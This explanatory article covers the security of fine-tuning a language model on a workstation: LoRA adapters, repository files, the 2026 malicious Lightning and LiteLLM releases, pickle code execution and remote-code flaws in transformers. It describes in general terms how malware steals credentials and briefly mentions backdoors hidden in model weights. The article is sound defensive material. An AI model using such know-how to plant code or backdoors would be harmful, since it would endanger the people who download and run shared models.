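# Fine-tuning a language model on a workstation: security and reliability from installation to upload

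## What happens between downloading a base model and uploading a tuned one?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A company or laboratory trains a general model at great expense and publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training. Other people download this base model and train it a little more so that it writes in a certain style or does one task better, and many publish the result. People share these models through model hubs, sites that store and distribute them. The largest belongs to the company Hugging Face, which says it hosts over two million models and 1.5 million datasets.

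Google describes building an AI application as a chain of at least three stages. One organisation trains a large general model, another team fine-tunes it, and the tuned model then goes into a product. Different companies may handle these stages and pass files to each other through hubs. Someone who tunes a model on a workstation is in the middle of this chain. They download files from strangers, do all the tuning work on one machine, and upload the results for other strangers to use.

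Suppose two people run a small software business and want a model that drafts replies to customers. They have a few thousand old support emails with good answers, and one workstation whose graphics card, NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, has 32 GB of memory. They choose IBM's *Granite-4.1-8B* (2026) as the base model. It came out on April 29 under the Apache 2.0 licence, so they may change it and pass it on.

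### Fitting eight billion weights on one card

Models of this kind usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 8 billion weights take 16 GB. The repository of IBM's *granite-4.1-8b* is 17.6 GB because the model actually has about 8.8 billion weights.

Running the model takes little more memory than that, but training all of it takes far more. For every weight, the training program computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust that weight, and Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages. Even at two bytes each, these four numbers per weight take up 64 GB for 8 billion weights, before counting the intermediate results of the computation. The cards in NVIDIA's current workstation line have 16 to 96 GB of memory, so one or two of them might have enough, but the team's card would not.

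The common way round this is an adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the base weights fixed and training a small correction beside them. Let W₀ be one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. Training leaves W₀ alone and learns two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W₀. For an input x the layer then computes

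h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

where r, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be, and the constant α sets its strength. A starts out with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is therefore zero at first, and training begins from exactly the behaviour of the base model.

Each of the 40 layers in Granite-4.1-8B has 32 attention heads of size 128, so its query matrix is 4096 by 4096, or 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, an example setting in AMD's guide to local tuning, B and A have 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is one for every 128 in the original matrix. If the team also adapts the value matrices, which are 4096 by 1024, each of those adds 81,920. Adapting both matrices in all 40 layers would train about 8.5 million weights and produce an adapter of about 17 MB, a thousandth the size of the base model. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on the same two kinds of matrix in GPT-3,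 which has 175 billion weights, and cut the checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB.

The base model still has to be in memory while the adapter trains. Unsloth, which makes a package for tuning models on local hardware, lists a minimum of 22 GB for an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits, or 6 GB if the base weights are stored at 4 bits each. The team has enough memory for the 16-bit version, with about 10 GB left over for longer texts and larger batches.

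### The steps in order

The work begins with installing software. IBM's model card lists commands for pip, Python's package installer, that name packages but not versions. Unsloth's install command installs the latest versions of the main training libraries, and AMD's guide offers a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. What gets installed therefore depends on the day the pair runs these commands. These packages are dependencies of the training run, as are the packages they require, most of which the pair will never have heard of.

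The next step is to download the base model from a hub, which keeps each model in a repository, a folder with a history. Each fixed version of the folder is called a revision and has a long identifier, the commit hash. By default, the download software described in Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* fetches the latest version of the main branch, which can change. In the Granite repository, the weights are about a month older than the current model card and signature file, so two people who downloaded "the same model" a few weeks apart could have different sets of files. A team that records the full commit hash can fetch the same set again. The download function does not accept the seven-character form that the web page displays.

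A hash, or checksum, is a short value that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same value, and changing a single bit gives a different one. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* lists a command that checks the team's local files against a chosen revision on the hub, which would catch a damaged download.

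Then the pair load their emails. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the word fragments the model processes, and a small program called the chat template puts each question and answer into the exact format the model requires. They have only a few thousand examples, so they may well add a public dataset from the hub.

During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state at a given moment. The training loop described in Hugging Face's *Trainer features* saves them at regular intervals and keeps them all unless the user sets a limit. When the user trains an adapter, the checkpoint includes the adapter's weights but not the base model's, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. To resume an interrupted run, the software also needs the optimizer's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number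 generator. This extra data can take up more space than the model. A user who asked *Which file sould be saved when finetuning Bert a classifcation task?* on Hugging Face's forum listed 2.1 GB of optimizer state and 1.1 GB of weights, roughly the ratio expected from Adam, which stores two averages per weight. The extra files aren't needed to run the model, and several are typically pickle files, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file.

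The team can publish the adapter by itself or merge it into the base model. Merging adds the scaled product BA to W₀ and saves the sum. The result is as large as the base model and runs a little faster than the base model with a separate adapter. In principle the merge is reversible, since subtracting the scaled product gives W₀ back, as Hu and colleagues point out. However, the merge command described in Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* returns a plain model with no function for removing the adapter, so it is worth keeping the adapter file.

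Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits each, 8.8 billion weights take 4.4 GB, plus some scaling factors, which fits on many laptops. People who run models locally often want the result as GGUF, a single file containing the weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template.

Packaging consists of putting the right files in one folder and writing a description. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes a command that uploads the whole current folder to the hub and creates the repository if none exists. According to Hugging Face's *Upload files to the Hub*, the program computes each file's hash as it sends the file and records the upload as one commit, or as several if the folder has many files. The program identifies the user's account to the hub with an access token, a secret string used in place of a password. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* distinguishes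 read tokens, write tokens and fine-grained tokens, which the owner can limit to particular repositories. Publishing requires a token with write permission, although anyone can download a public base model without a token.

After the upload, strangers can run the tuned model, convert it or tune it again. For example, *granite 4.1 8b FP8 DYNAMIC* is a third party's quantized copy of Granite itself, about half the original size.

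### What the repository contains

If the pair merge their adapter and keep the usual layout, their repository will look much like IBM's.

| File | Size in IBM's repository | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Four numbered .safetensors files | 17.6 GB together | Hold the weights, with a short description of each tensor and no executable code |
| model.safetensors.index.json | 29.9 kB | Maps each tensor to the file that holds it |
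| config.json | 803 bytes | Gives the architecture: number of layers, sizes of matrices |
| generation_config.json | 147 bytes | Sets defaults for producing text |
| tokenizer.json, vocab.json, merges.txt | 9.7 MB together | Contain the rules for cutting text into tokens |
| tokenizer_config.json, special_tokens_map.json | 18.3 kB together | Set tokenizer options and define marker tokens, such as the one that ends a text |
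| chat_template.jinja | 6.1 kB | Turns a conversation into the text the model reads |
| README.md | 32.3 kB | The model card: description, licence, instructions |
| model.sig | 11.1 kB | IBM's signature |
| .gitattributes | 1.5 kB | Marks which files go to large-file storage |

Weights make up almost all of the bytes, but the loading software also needs the small files to interpret the weights and prepare every input. Some repositories, though not IBM's, also contain remote code, which consists of Python files that the loading library may download and run.

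A signature proves cryptographically that the holder of a key or identity approved specific content. IBM has signed all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face. Its signature does not cover the merged weights, so the pair would need to leave IBM's model.sig out of the upload and sign the new files themselves.

An adapter-only repository is much smaller. It contains the adapter's weights in adapter_model.safetensors, its settings in adapter_config.json, and a model card. The settings file names the base model and has a field for its revision, which is empty in Hugging Face's examples. If that field is empty, the software fetches the current version of the base model unless the user specifies otherwise, and people who use the adapter depend on IBM's repository as well as the team's.

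### Whom the work depends on

| Step | People and systems that could spoil it |
|---|---|
| Install packages | The packages' authors, the authors of every dependency, the index that serves the files |
| Download the base model | IBM, anyone else who can write to IBM's repository, the hub |
| Load data | Whoever wrote or collected the data |
| Train and save checkpoints | All the installed code, which now runs with the data in reach |
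| Merge and quantize | The authors of the conversion tools |
| Package and upload | The two people themselves, and anyone or anything that can read their token |
| Download by others | The team, the hub, and everyone in the rows above |

The damage can affect the workstation, the model or the people who download it. The workstation is harmed when somebody else's code runs there with the team's own permissions. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found malicious models on Hugging Face containing code that collects system details, steals credentials or opens a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands. None of this code needs to change the weights, so the pair could tune and publish a good model while an outsider receives a copy of their customers' emails.

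The model is damaged when its weights, or the files around them, differ from what the team meant to make. Google's examples include slightly altered weights and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only on certain inputs. An attacker can sometimes cause this damage without running code on the workstation, for instance through bad training data. A mistake in merging can also ruin a model.

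Anyone who downloads the tuned model also gets whatever is wrong with its files. Downloaders can be harmed even when the workstation and the model on it are sound, because anyone who obtains the team's write token can replace the published files on the hub without changing the good copy at the office.

In the example, a single user account holds the emails, the adapter and the access token. The login command saves the token to a file at a standard location in the user's home directory, and a plain write token gives access to every repository its owner can write to, including those of an organisation the owner belongs to. Any program the pair run can ordinarily read both the emails and the token, including a package that pip installed as a dependency of a dependency. If an update to that package contains hostile code, the code can copy the emails, change the adapter before the team uploads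 it, and publish other files under the team's name. People who follow the main branch then receive the result with their next download. Having two people on the team adds little protection if both use the same login.

Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each machine or use, and fine-grained tokens for production. A narrower token limits what a thief can reach, but the thief can still change the repository the token is meant to update. Tokens from the browser login expire, but the software renews them automatically as long as somebody keeps using them, so expiry offers little protection while hostile code is still on the machine. Google's argument for signing models depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. A team that signs on the machine where it trained could put a valid signature on weights that a malicious package had already altered.

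## Can installing the training software compromise the workstation?

Installing training software can compromise the workstation. In 2026, attackers used this route three times, through two packages that people who fine-tune models often install. In all three cases, the malicious code came from the usual site under the package's real name, so checking the spelling of the install command would not have helped.

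### What one install command does

When the pair run an install command, pip looks up the available versions of the named package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site that serves most Python packages. It picks the newest compatible version and reads its list of requirements, each of which gives a package name and usually a range, such as "version 1.60 or later". For each requirement, pip picks the newest version in the range and reads that version's requirements in turn, building a tree of dependencies until nothing is missing. If two packages need incompatible versions of a third, pip goes back and tries older versions.

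A version range with no upper limit also accepts versions that don't exist yet. When attackers published hostile versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, 2,054 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that directly required LiteLLM would have accepted a hostile version, according to BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*. Pip can also take a package from the wrong site. For five days in December 2022, Linux users who installed the nightly build of PyTorch, the library most model training uses, got a hostile package called torchtriton because pip gave the copy on PyPI priority over the real package of the same name on PyTorch's own index.

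Some packages run code during installation. pip usually downloads a wheel, an archive that it only has to unpack, but if a package is available only as source code, pip has to build it first, which runs scripts included with the package. More often, the code runs when the training script imports the package and Python executes the package's `__init__.py` file.

Python can also run a package's code every time it starts. The folder that holds installed packages may contain startup files, ending in .pth, that mainly list other places to look for packages. Python executes any line in them that begins with "import". NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* describes this as a well-documented feature that attackers keep using because nobody has to import the package. Running pip, opening a notebook or starting an unrelated training run is enough to trigger the code.

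### PyTorch Lightning, 30 April 2026

PyTorch Lightning provides a ready-made training loop. It is available on PyPI under two names, lightning and the older pytorch-lightning. The security company Snyk reports that lightning is downloaded about 311,000 times a day. On 30 April 2026, someone published two versions of lightning, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, that contained code to steal credentials.

In *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, Costa compared these files with the last good release, 2.6.1, from January. Normally, a GitHub release goes with an automatic build that uploads three related packages within five seconds of each other. The April versions had no GitHub release or build run, and only one of the three packages appeared. The uploads came from a machine running Python 3.14.3, while the January upload had used 3.9.25. Costa concludes that the attacker had valid publishing credentials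 and bypassed the build system. The project published with a long-lived PyPI token, which works from any machine. Nobody has said publicly how the attacker got a credential, and the maintainers still listed the cause as under investigation when they last updated their advisory on 12 May.

Reports differ on whether installing the package was enough to run the malicious code. Costa found 19 lines added near the top of the package's opening file, which would run at import, and Hopper (2026) also says the code was triggered at import. Those lines started a background task that downloaded a JavaScript runtime from GitHub and used it to run an 11 MB scrambled script. The task hid its output, and training could continue as usual. The maintainers' advisory, which appears in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), does not settle the question, but it tells anyone who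 has installed or is running an affected version to assume that the environment may be compromised. This is the safer rule because few people can be sure that no program on their machine has imported a given package.

Costa found routines in the script for collecting GitHub tokens, tokens for publishing to the JavaScript package index npm, and credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts. Researchers who ran the code in sandboxes reported that it also targeted cryptocurrency wallets, VPN settings and command histories, though Costa could not see this in a first analysis of the script.

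Hopper reports that the security company Socket flagged both versions 18 minutes after upload and that PyPI quarantined them within hours. In the meantime, the attacker had replaced 2.6.2 with 2.6.3, mainly to remove debugging messages. Costa takes this as a sign of a person working by hand. When an outside researcher opened an issue on the project's GitHub page to escalate the warning, an account with the project's name closed it within about a minute and posted a mocking picture.

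A team that checked its installed packages afterwards against only OSV's entry and GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) could also have missed the malicious version. Both records file the advisory under pytorch-lightning, a package Snyk found clean. A separate record, GCVE's *Malicious code in lightning (PyPI)* (2026), correctly names the package as lightning.

The maintainers told users to delete both versions, replace every credential that might have leaked, rebuild affected systems from a known clean state and go back to 2.6.1. Uninstalling the package is not enough, because stolen keys would still work and the code may have left something behind on the system.

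### LiteLLM, March and October 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that gives other software one interface to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, as well as to local models. It does not train models, but teams often install it beside their tuning tools, for example to compare a tuned model with a commercial one, and agent frameworks may install it as a dependency. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the gateway is a good target because it holds the keys to all the services behind it.

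The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its automated release system. Attackers had taken over part of Trivy's distribution. According to Akamai, they used a stolen token to point 76 of 77 existing version labels of Trivy's GitHub component at hostile code. Projects that ran the scanner under a familiar version number could therefore run the attackers' code. LiteLLM believes its publishing credentials leaked this way. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that attackers had also compromised Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, in 2024 through a script injection in its GitHub build.

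On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the malicious code in 1.82.7 was in the gateway's server file. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that ran the code whenever any Python program started on the machine. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the malware as running on install, which is roughly true of 1.82.8 because it needed only the next start of Python. The code searched for SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, the settings in which many programs keep their tokens. An engineer found the malware while investigating a crash caused by a bug in the startup file, which launched a new Python process that read the same file and launched another. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

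Estimates of the exposure vary. LiteLLM says the versions were up for about 40 minutes, and BestHub gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. The consultancy lilMONSTER, summarising PyPI's report, gives 2 hours 32 minutes until quarantine and more than 119,000 combined downloads of LiteLLM and a second package, Telnyx. In August the security firm CloudSEK published an estimate of the damage, based on stolen data that the attackers had left publicly accessible. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports the totals as more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble and test software.

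After March, LiteLLM began splitting its release process into isolated parts and replacing stored publishing passwords with short-lived ones. Both measures make publishing credentials harder to steal, but in October an attacker took control of the release process itself.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is LiteLLM's own account of the causes. On 27 May someone at the company committed a settings file to a public repository, and the file contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token with unrestricted access, belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker used the token to run jobs in internal repositories and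 collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protections on the release repository and redirect it to hostile code. The attacker then started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the office-device rule anyway.

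Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so this is not a count of victims. Some of the stolen credentials were certainly live. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the Amazon cloud logins could reach, a known way of running up bills on other people's accounts. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote on 26 October.

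*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) traces the credential theft to a startup file that used Python's startup hooks, as in March. Cornelißen reports that the code collected, among other things, passwords saved in browsers and the tokens of AI coding tools, which a personal workstation is likely to hold. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the hostile version, so a signature check would have passed.

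### Exact versions and lock files

Pinning means specifying one exact version of a package. A team that had already pinned lightning 2.6.1 or LiteLLM 1.82.6 could have run its install command during an attack and still received the good file. The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs, because the image was built with pinned dependencies. According to lilMONSTER, 40 to 50% of users had no such protection.

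Pinning one package does not fix the versions of the packages it requires. LiteLLM's warning in March also applied to people who had never asked for LiteLLM but whose other packages required it without a fixed version. A lock file deals with this by recording the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, preferably with the hash of each file that the installer may accept. The hashes also protect against the method used on Trivy, where attackers put new content behind an old label, because the new content has a different hash and the installer stops with an error.

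Neither measure protects a team when it updates its packages. Upgrading replaces the locked versions with newer ones, and the new lock file records their hashes as correct even if the files are hostile. Later checks against those hashes show only that the files have not changed since the team locked them. Hopper notes that any automated build that ran the upgrade command of uv, another Python installer, while the hostile Lightning versions were available would have downloaded one.

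Pinning also keeps old flaws in place. The Lightning maintainers recommended 2.6.1, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3624* (2026) later listed every version through 2.6.5 as vulnerable to attack through a crafted checkpoint. In March, LiteLLM recommended 1.82.6 or earlier, but 1.82.6 turned out to have a flaw in how the gateway checks keys, which LiteLLM fixed in 1.83.7. Both versions were reasonable choices at the time, but a team that pinned either one and never updated it would still be running software with published vulnerabilities.

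### Waiting before using a new release

Some installers, including uv, can ignore releases younger than a chosen age. This defence best fits the three attacks because PyPI removed every hostile version within hours. A team that waited even one day before accepting new releases would have avoided them all, including during an upgrade. A week would be safer, because torchtriton was available for five days.

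Waiting before installing a new release gives other people time to install it first and notice any problem. Automated scanning by companies such as Socket might also find the problem, so protection does not depend entirely on other users being harmed. But waiting helps only if someone else finds the problem in that time. It would not protect against a package that does nothing harmful for a month, or one whose author was hostile from the start and that attracts no attention.

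Waiting before installing new releases also delays security fixes. LiteLLM released its first clean version after the March attack, 1.83.0, on 30 March. That version also fixed several older flaws, including a critical one that let outsiders bypass the login in some configurations. A team with a seven-day wait would have received those fixes on 6 April. The delay may matter more than it used to. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that attackers with AI agents can immediately use a public patch as a guide to the flaw it repairs. LiteLLM has since begun giving some organisations the fixes for its most severe flaws before publishing them. Everyone else gets those fixes when the details become public, so a team with a seven-day wait would install them a week after that.

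Waiting before installing updates is usually worthwhile on a tuning workstation. A training library that accepts no outside connections gives an attacker few ways to exploit a flaw, provided the team is careful about the files it opens. Waiting is riskier for a gateway that answers requests over a network, because it is more exposed. It is sensible to wait by default and make an exception for one named package at one exact version, after reading the advisory that explains the urgency.

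### Separating the training environment

Python's virtual environments keep each project's packages in a separate folder. This prevents version conflicts between projects, and a startup file installed in one environment runs only when that environment's Python starts. Virtual environments do not protect the user's files, because installed code still runs under the user's account.

A container or virtual machine can hide those files if the team gives it access only to the folders it needs. If the pair had imported the hostile Lightning version inside a container with no access to their home directory, the code would have found no cloud logins or tokens there. It could still have read the emails, which training needs, and altered the adapter. A ready-made container is not automatically safer than a package. In October the hostile LiteLLM release also went out as an official Docker image, and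 for a time the labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to it, according to Cornelißen. A team that uses such images should pin them by hash as well.

Cutting the network during training protects the emails. The Lightning code had to download its runtime before it could do anything, and both LiteLLM attacks sent what they found to an outside server. Installation needs a connection, so the pair can install everything with no private data present, then disconnect the container before adding the emails. Hostile code could still save what it finds and send it when the connection returns, so the pair should copy the finished adapter out and delete the container without reconnecting it.

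The gateway belongs in a separate environment from the trainer. Not installing a package at all is even better, if possible. When attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service over the web instead of installing the package.

### Keeping publishing credentials elsewhere

Downloading a public base model doesn't require a hub token, so the pair can keep their publishing token on a second computer, copy the finished files there and upload them from it. Code like Lightning's, which looked specifically for publishing tokens, would then find none on the workstation that let it release anything under their name. It could still steal the emails, and if it changed the adapter before the pair copied it, they would upload the changed version.

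Where a token is necessary, its scope determines what someone who steals it can access. Costa suggests that Lightning's two sibling packages were not compromised, possibly because the stolen credential worked only for lightning, though the attacker may instead have chosen the most useful target. At LiteLLM, one unrestricted token stored in an experimental tool gave access to every repository the organisation had. Deleting an exposed key from public view does not disable it, and LiteLLM's key still worked more than four months after staff had removed the file containing it.

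## Can opening a checkpoint or dataset run someone else's code?

Opening a downloaded model can run a stranger's code if the weights are in pickle, a format whose files contain instructions for the computer to carry out, or if the repository includes Python files that the loading library imports along with the weights. On the pair's workstation, that code could reach the same files as a hostile package. Current versions of the usual libraries block both by default, but researchers found several ways around those defaults in 2025 and 2026.

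### Why a pickle can run code

Pickle has to save nearly every type of Python object, including types its designers never saw, so it stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. When a program opens the file, the loader follows the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack. Most instructions are simple, such as adding a number to the stack or gathering the top few items into a list. But one imports a function or class by name from any Python module on the machine, and another calls a function on the stack with the arguments beside it.

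Even a harmless pickle checkpoint needs to name functions and have the loader call them. To restore a tensor, the file names PyTorch's function for rebuilding tensors, gives the shape and location of the numbers, and has the loader call the function. The format doesn't limit files to functions like this one, so a pickle can instead name one of the functions that come with Python for starting other programs. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) trace the danger to `__reduce__`, the method by which an object specifies what the loader should call to rebuild it.

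PyTorch's ordinary checkpoint files, which usually end in .bin, .pt or .pth, are zip archives with a pickle inside. The pickle can call a function during loading, before the user's program receives anything it could inspect. The same file can then rebuild the weights correctly, so the user gets a working model and no error.

### What a safetensors file contains

A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header is written in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and the positions where its numbers begin and end. The rest of the file contains the numbers. If one of Granite's 4096-by-4096 query matrices came first, its entry would list the type BF16 (a 16-bit number format), the shape [4096, 4096] and the positions 0 and 33,554,432, because its 16,777,216 weights take two bytes each.

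The safetensors format has no instructions for importing or calling anything. The loader checks that the header is valid JSON and no larger than 100 MB, and that each tensor's byte range has the right length for its type and shape. The ranges must also continue to the end of the file without gaps or overlaps, so nobody can hide other data between the tensors. These checks cover only the file's form, so a file with altered weights can still pass them.

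### PyTorch's weights-only loading

Many older models exist only as pickles, and training programs still write pickle files. PyTorch has a restricted loader for these files, which a program selects by passing `weights_only=True` to `torch.load`. The loader reads the same instructions but accepts only functions and classes on an approved list, mainly those needed for tensors and plain Python containers. If the file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error. The user can then add a class to the list or turn the restriction off.

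Before PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, `torch.load` used the unrestricted loader unless the program chose otherwise. Version 2.6 made the restricted loader the default. This protects people who run old scripts that don't set `weights_only`, but not people whose scripts pass `weights_only=False`, which is a tempting way to get rid of the error when the restricted loader rejects a file.

CVE-2025-32434 (CVE numbers identify publicly recorded security flaws) allowed a crafted file to run code through the restricted loader, even with `weights_only=True`. It became public in April 2025, and Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and 2.6 fixed it, so a team that opens pickles should check its PyTorch version before it checks the setting.

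### Files for resuming and converting

A checkpoint folder can contain pickle files even when the weights are stored as safetensors. Hugging Face's training loop pickles the data for resuming a run into optimizer.pt, scheduler.pt and rng_state.pth (the random-number state), and the run's settings into training_args.bin.

*CVE-2026-1839* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), describes a separate flaw in how the training loop in Hugging Face's transformers library loaded the random-state file. The loop loaded the file without passing `weights_only=True`. The surrounding code was meant to permit a few extra types safely, but it gives no protection in PyTorch versions below 2.6. On those versions, resuming a run from a malicious checkpoint would have run the attacker's code. The flaw is fixed in transformers 5.0.0rc3.

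The settings file holds a complete Python object, which the restricted loader rejects unless the user approves its type. Someone who only wants to see which learning rate another team used may therefore turn off the restriction for that file. Opening the file in a text editor or reading the model card is safer.

LLaMA-Factory, a tool with a web interface for tuning language models, had two flaws of this sort. One affected versions up to 0.9.3. When a user entered a checkpoint path in the interface, the tool loaded the value head from a file at that location without the restriction. The value head is a small extra layer that some reinforcement-learning methods train alongside the model. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-53002*, the victim would notice nothing, and version 0.9.4 contains the fix. The pair could have run into this flaw by continuing from somebody else's checkpoint, without thinking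 of the value head as a separate file.

The second flaw was in a script that converts Baichuan 2 models to the layout of Meta's LLaMA models. It called `torch.load` on every .bin file in the input folder. NVD's *CVE-2025-46567* (2025) lists 1.0.0 as the version with the fix, but the record for the other flaw, published eight weeks later, still puts the project at 0.9.x. Users can't rely on the 1.0.0 number, so it is safer to run any such script under a recent PyTorch, in a container without private data.

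Conversion scripts deserve this caution because people run them on files they have just downloaded. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a transformers converter for a family of speech models that used a string from the checkpoint to execute Python code. The restricted pickle loader would not have prevented this, because the danger came from how the converter used ordinary text.

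To continue tuning someone else's model, the pair need only the weights, the tokenizer and a few settings files. They can leave the optimizer and random-state files on the hub. Loading those files to resume their own interrupted run doesn't carry the same risk, because they wrote them themselves.

### Python files in the repository

The pair's base model comes as safetensors, so opening its weights runs no code. Loading other safetensors repositories can run code, because the loading library also reads config.json. A field in that file named `auto_map` can link the library's general model and tokenizer classes to Python files in the repository. If the user calls the standard loading function, `from_pretrained`, with `trust_remote_code=True`, the library downloads those files and Python executes them before the library reads any weights. The setting is off by default, and loading a model that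 needs such code then stops with an error.

The feature exists because a configuration file can describe a standard architecture in a few numbers, but a new kind of attention needs its own code. Siddiq and colleagues explain that if the code didn't come with the model, every user would have to write that part again. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, is distributed this way.

To measure how common it is, Siddiq and colleagues collected the file lists of every model repository on five hubs and picked out those with a tag for custom code, or with Python files whose names the loading libraries recognise. They counted every repository on OpenMMLab because it has its own loading library.

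| Hub | Share with custom code | Number with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

Only a small share of Hugging Face repositories contain custom code, but 64.4% of those hold text-generation models, the kind the pair would download. The figures may be a little high, since some of these models might load without their Python files. The number of new repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues connect the peak with the releases of Llama 4 on 5 April and Qwen-3 on 29 April, though Qwen-3 came too late in the month to explain much of it.

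They then narrowed the 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that could run during loading, and ran three programs that search for risky code and one that searches for signs of malware. Each of the four flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories. These rates are a poor guide to how many repositories are malicious. Assert statements, which are ordinary checks that programmers leave in their code, made up 78% of the findings from Bandit, one of the code checkers. More than four fifths of the malware tool's matches were for a 3D drawing format.

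Two of the less frequent findings matter more when deciding whether to allow remote code. The most common weakness that the checker Semgrep found on Hugging Face was unsafe data loading, largely through pickle, so a user who allows remote code for a safetensors model may still end up opening a pickle. Bandit found 3,803 places where the repositories' code downloads something else from the hub unsafely, typically without pinning a revision. A team could read all the code, pin the repository to one commit and still receive different files from that second download.

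The five hubs offered limited protection when Siddiq and colleagues reviewed them in October 2025. Only Hugging Face documented automatic scanning of uploads, and OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed each contribution. None of the five ran a model's custom code in isolation. Hugging Face's verified badges confirm an organisation's identity but do not mean anyone has audited its code.

Siddiq and colleagues also read what developers write about `trust_remote_code` and the equivalent setting on PyTorch Hub. They kept 612 discussions from a much larger set of search results, most of them bug reports and proposed code changes on GitHub. Two of the researchers independently selected the relevant discussions. They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a senior colleague resolved their disagreements.

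Some of the developers feared malicious code or had company rules against it, and some edited model files by hand to avoid turning the setting on. Others mostly wanted their models to load. They complained that the setting did not reach every part of the library, that hosting services did not allow it, or that an update had broken it. They asked the maintainers to build the model's code into the official library. Some misunderstood the setting, thinking it only let the library read a model's metadata or confusing it with choosing a revision. People tend to post when something goes wrong, so this collection can't show how common each view is. The misunderstandings are still worrying because the error message suggests turning the setting on, and a user who thinks it concerns metadata has no reason to hesitate.

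### Flaws that bypassed the setting

In 2026, remote code could sometimes run in transformers and in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, even when `trust_remote_code` was off, which should have prevented it.

| Flaw | Vulnerable versions | Conditions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x | The user also has the kernels package | 5.3.0 |
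| CVE-2026-5241 | transformers 5.2.0 | The configuration describes a LightGlue model | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-80047 | transformers 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | Saves Python files without consent, but does not run them | 5.17.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers 0.37.0 | The repository contains a file named None.py | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | The repository changes during a first download | 0.38.0 |
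| CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | Custom code comes from a second repository or a local copy | 0.38.0 |

CVE-2026-4372 is the most serious of these for people who tune language models. When transformers opened config.json, it copied every field into its configuration object, including fields meant only for internal use. One of these internal fields selects the code that computes attention. If the field's value looked like the name of a hub repository, the library downloaded that repository and imported its Python code without checking `trust_remote_code`. Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, showed that one extra line in config.json was enough to exploit it and that the model then loaded normally.

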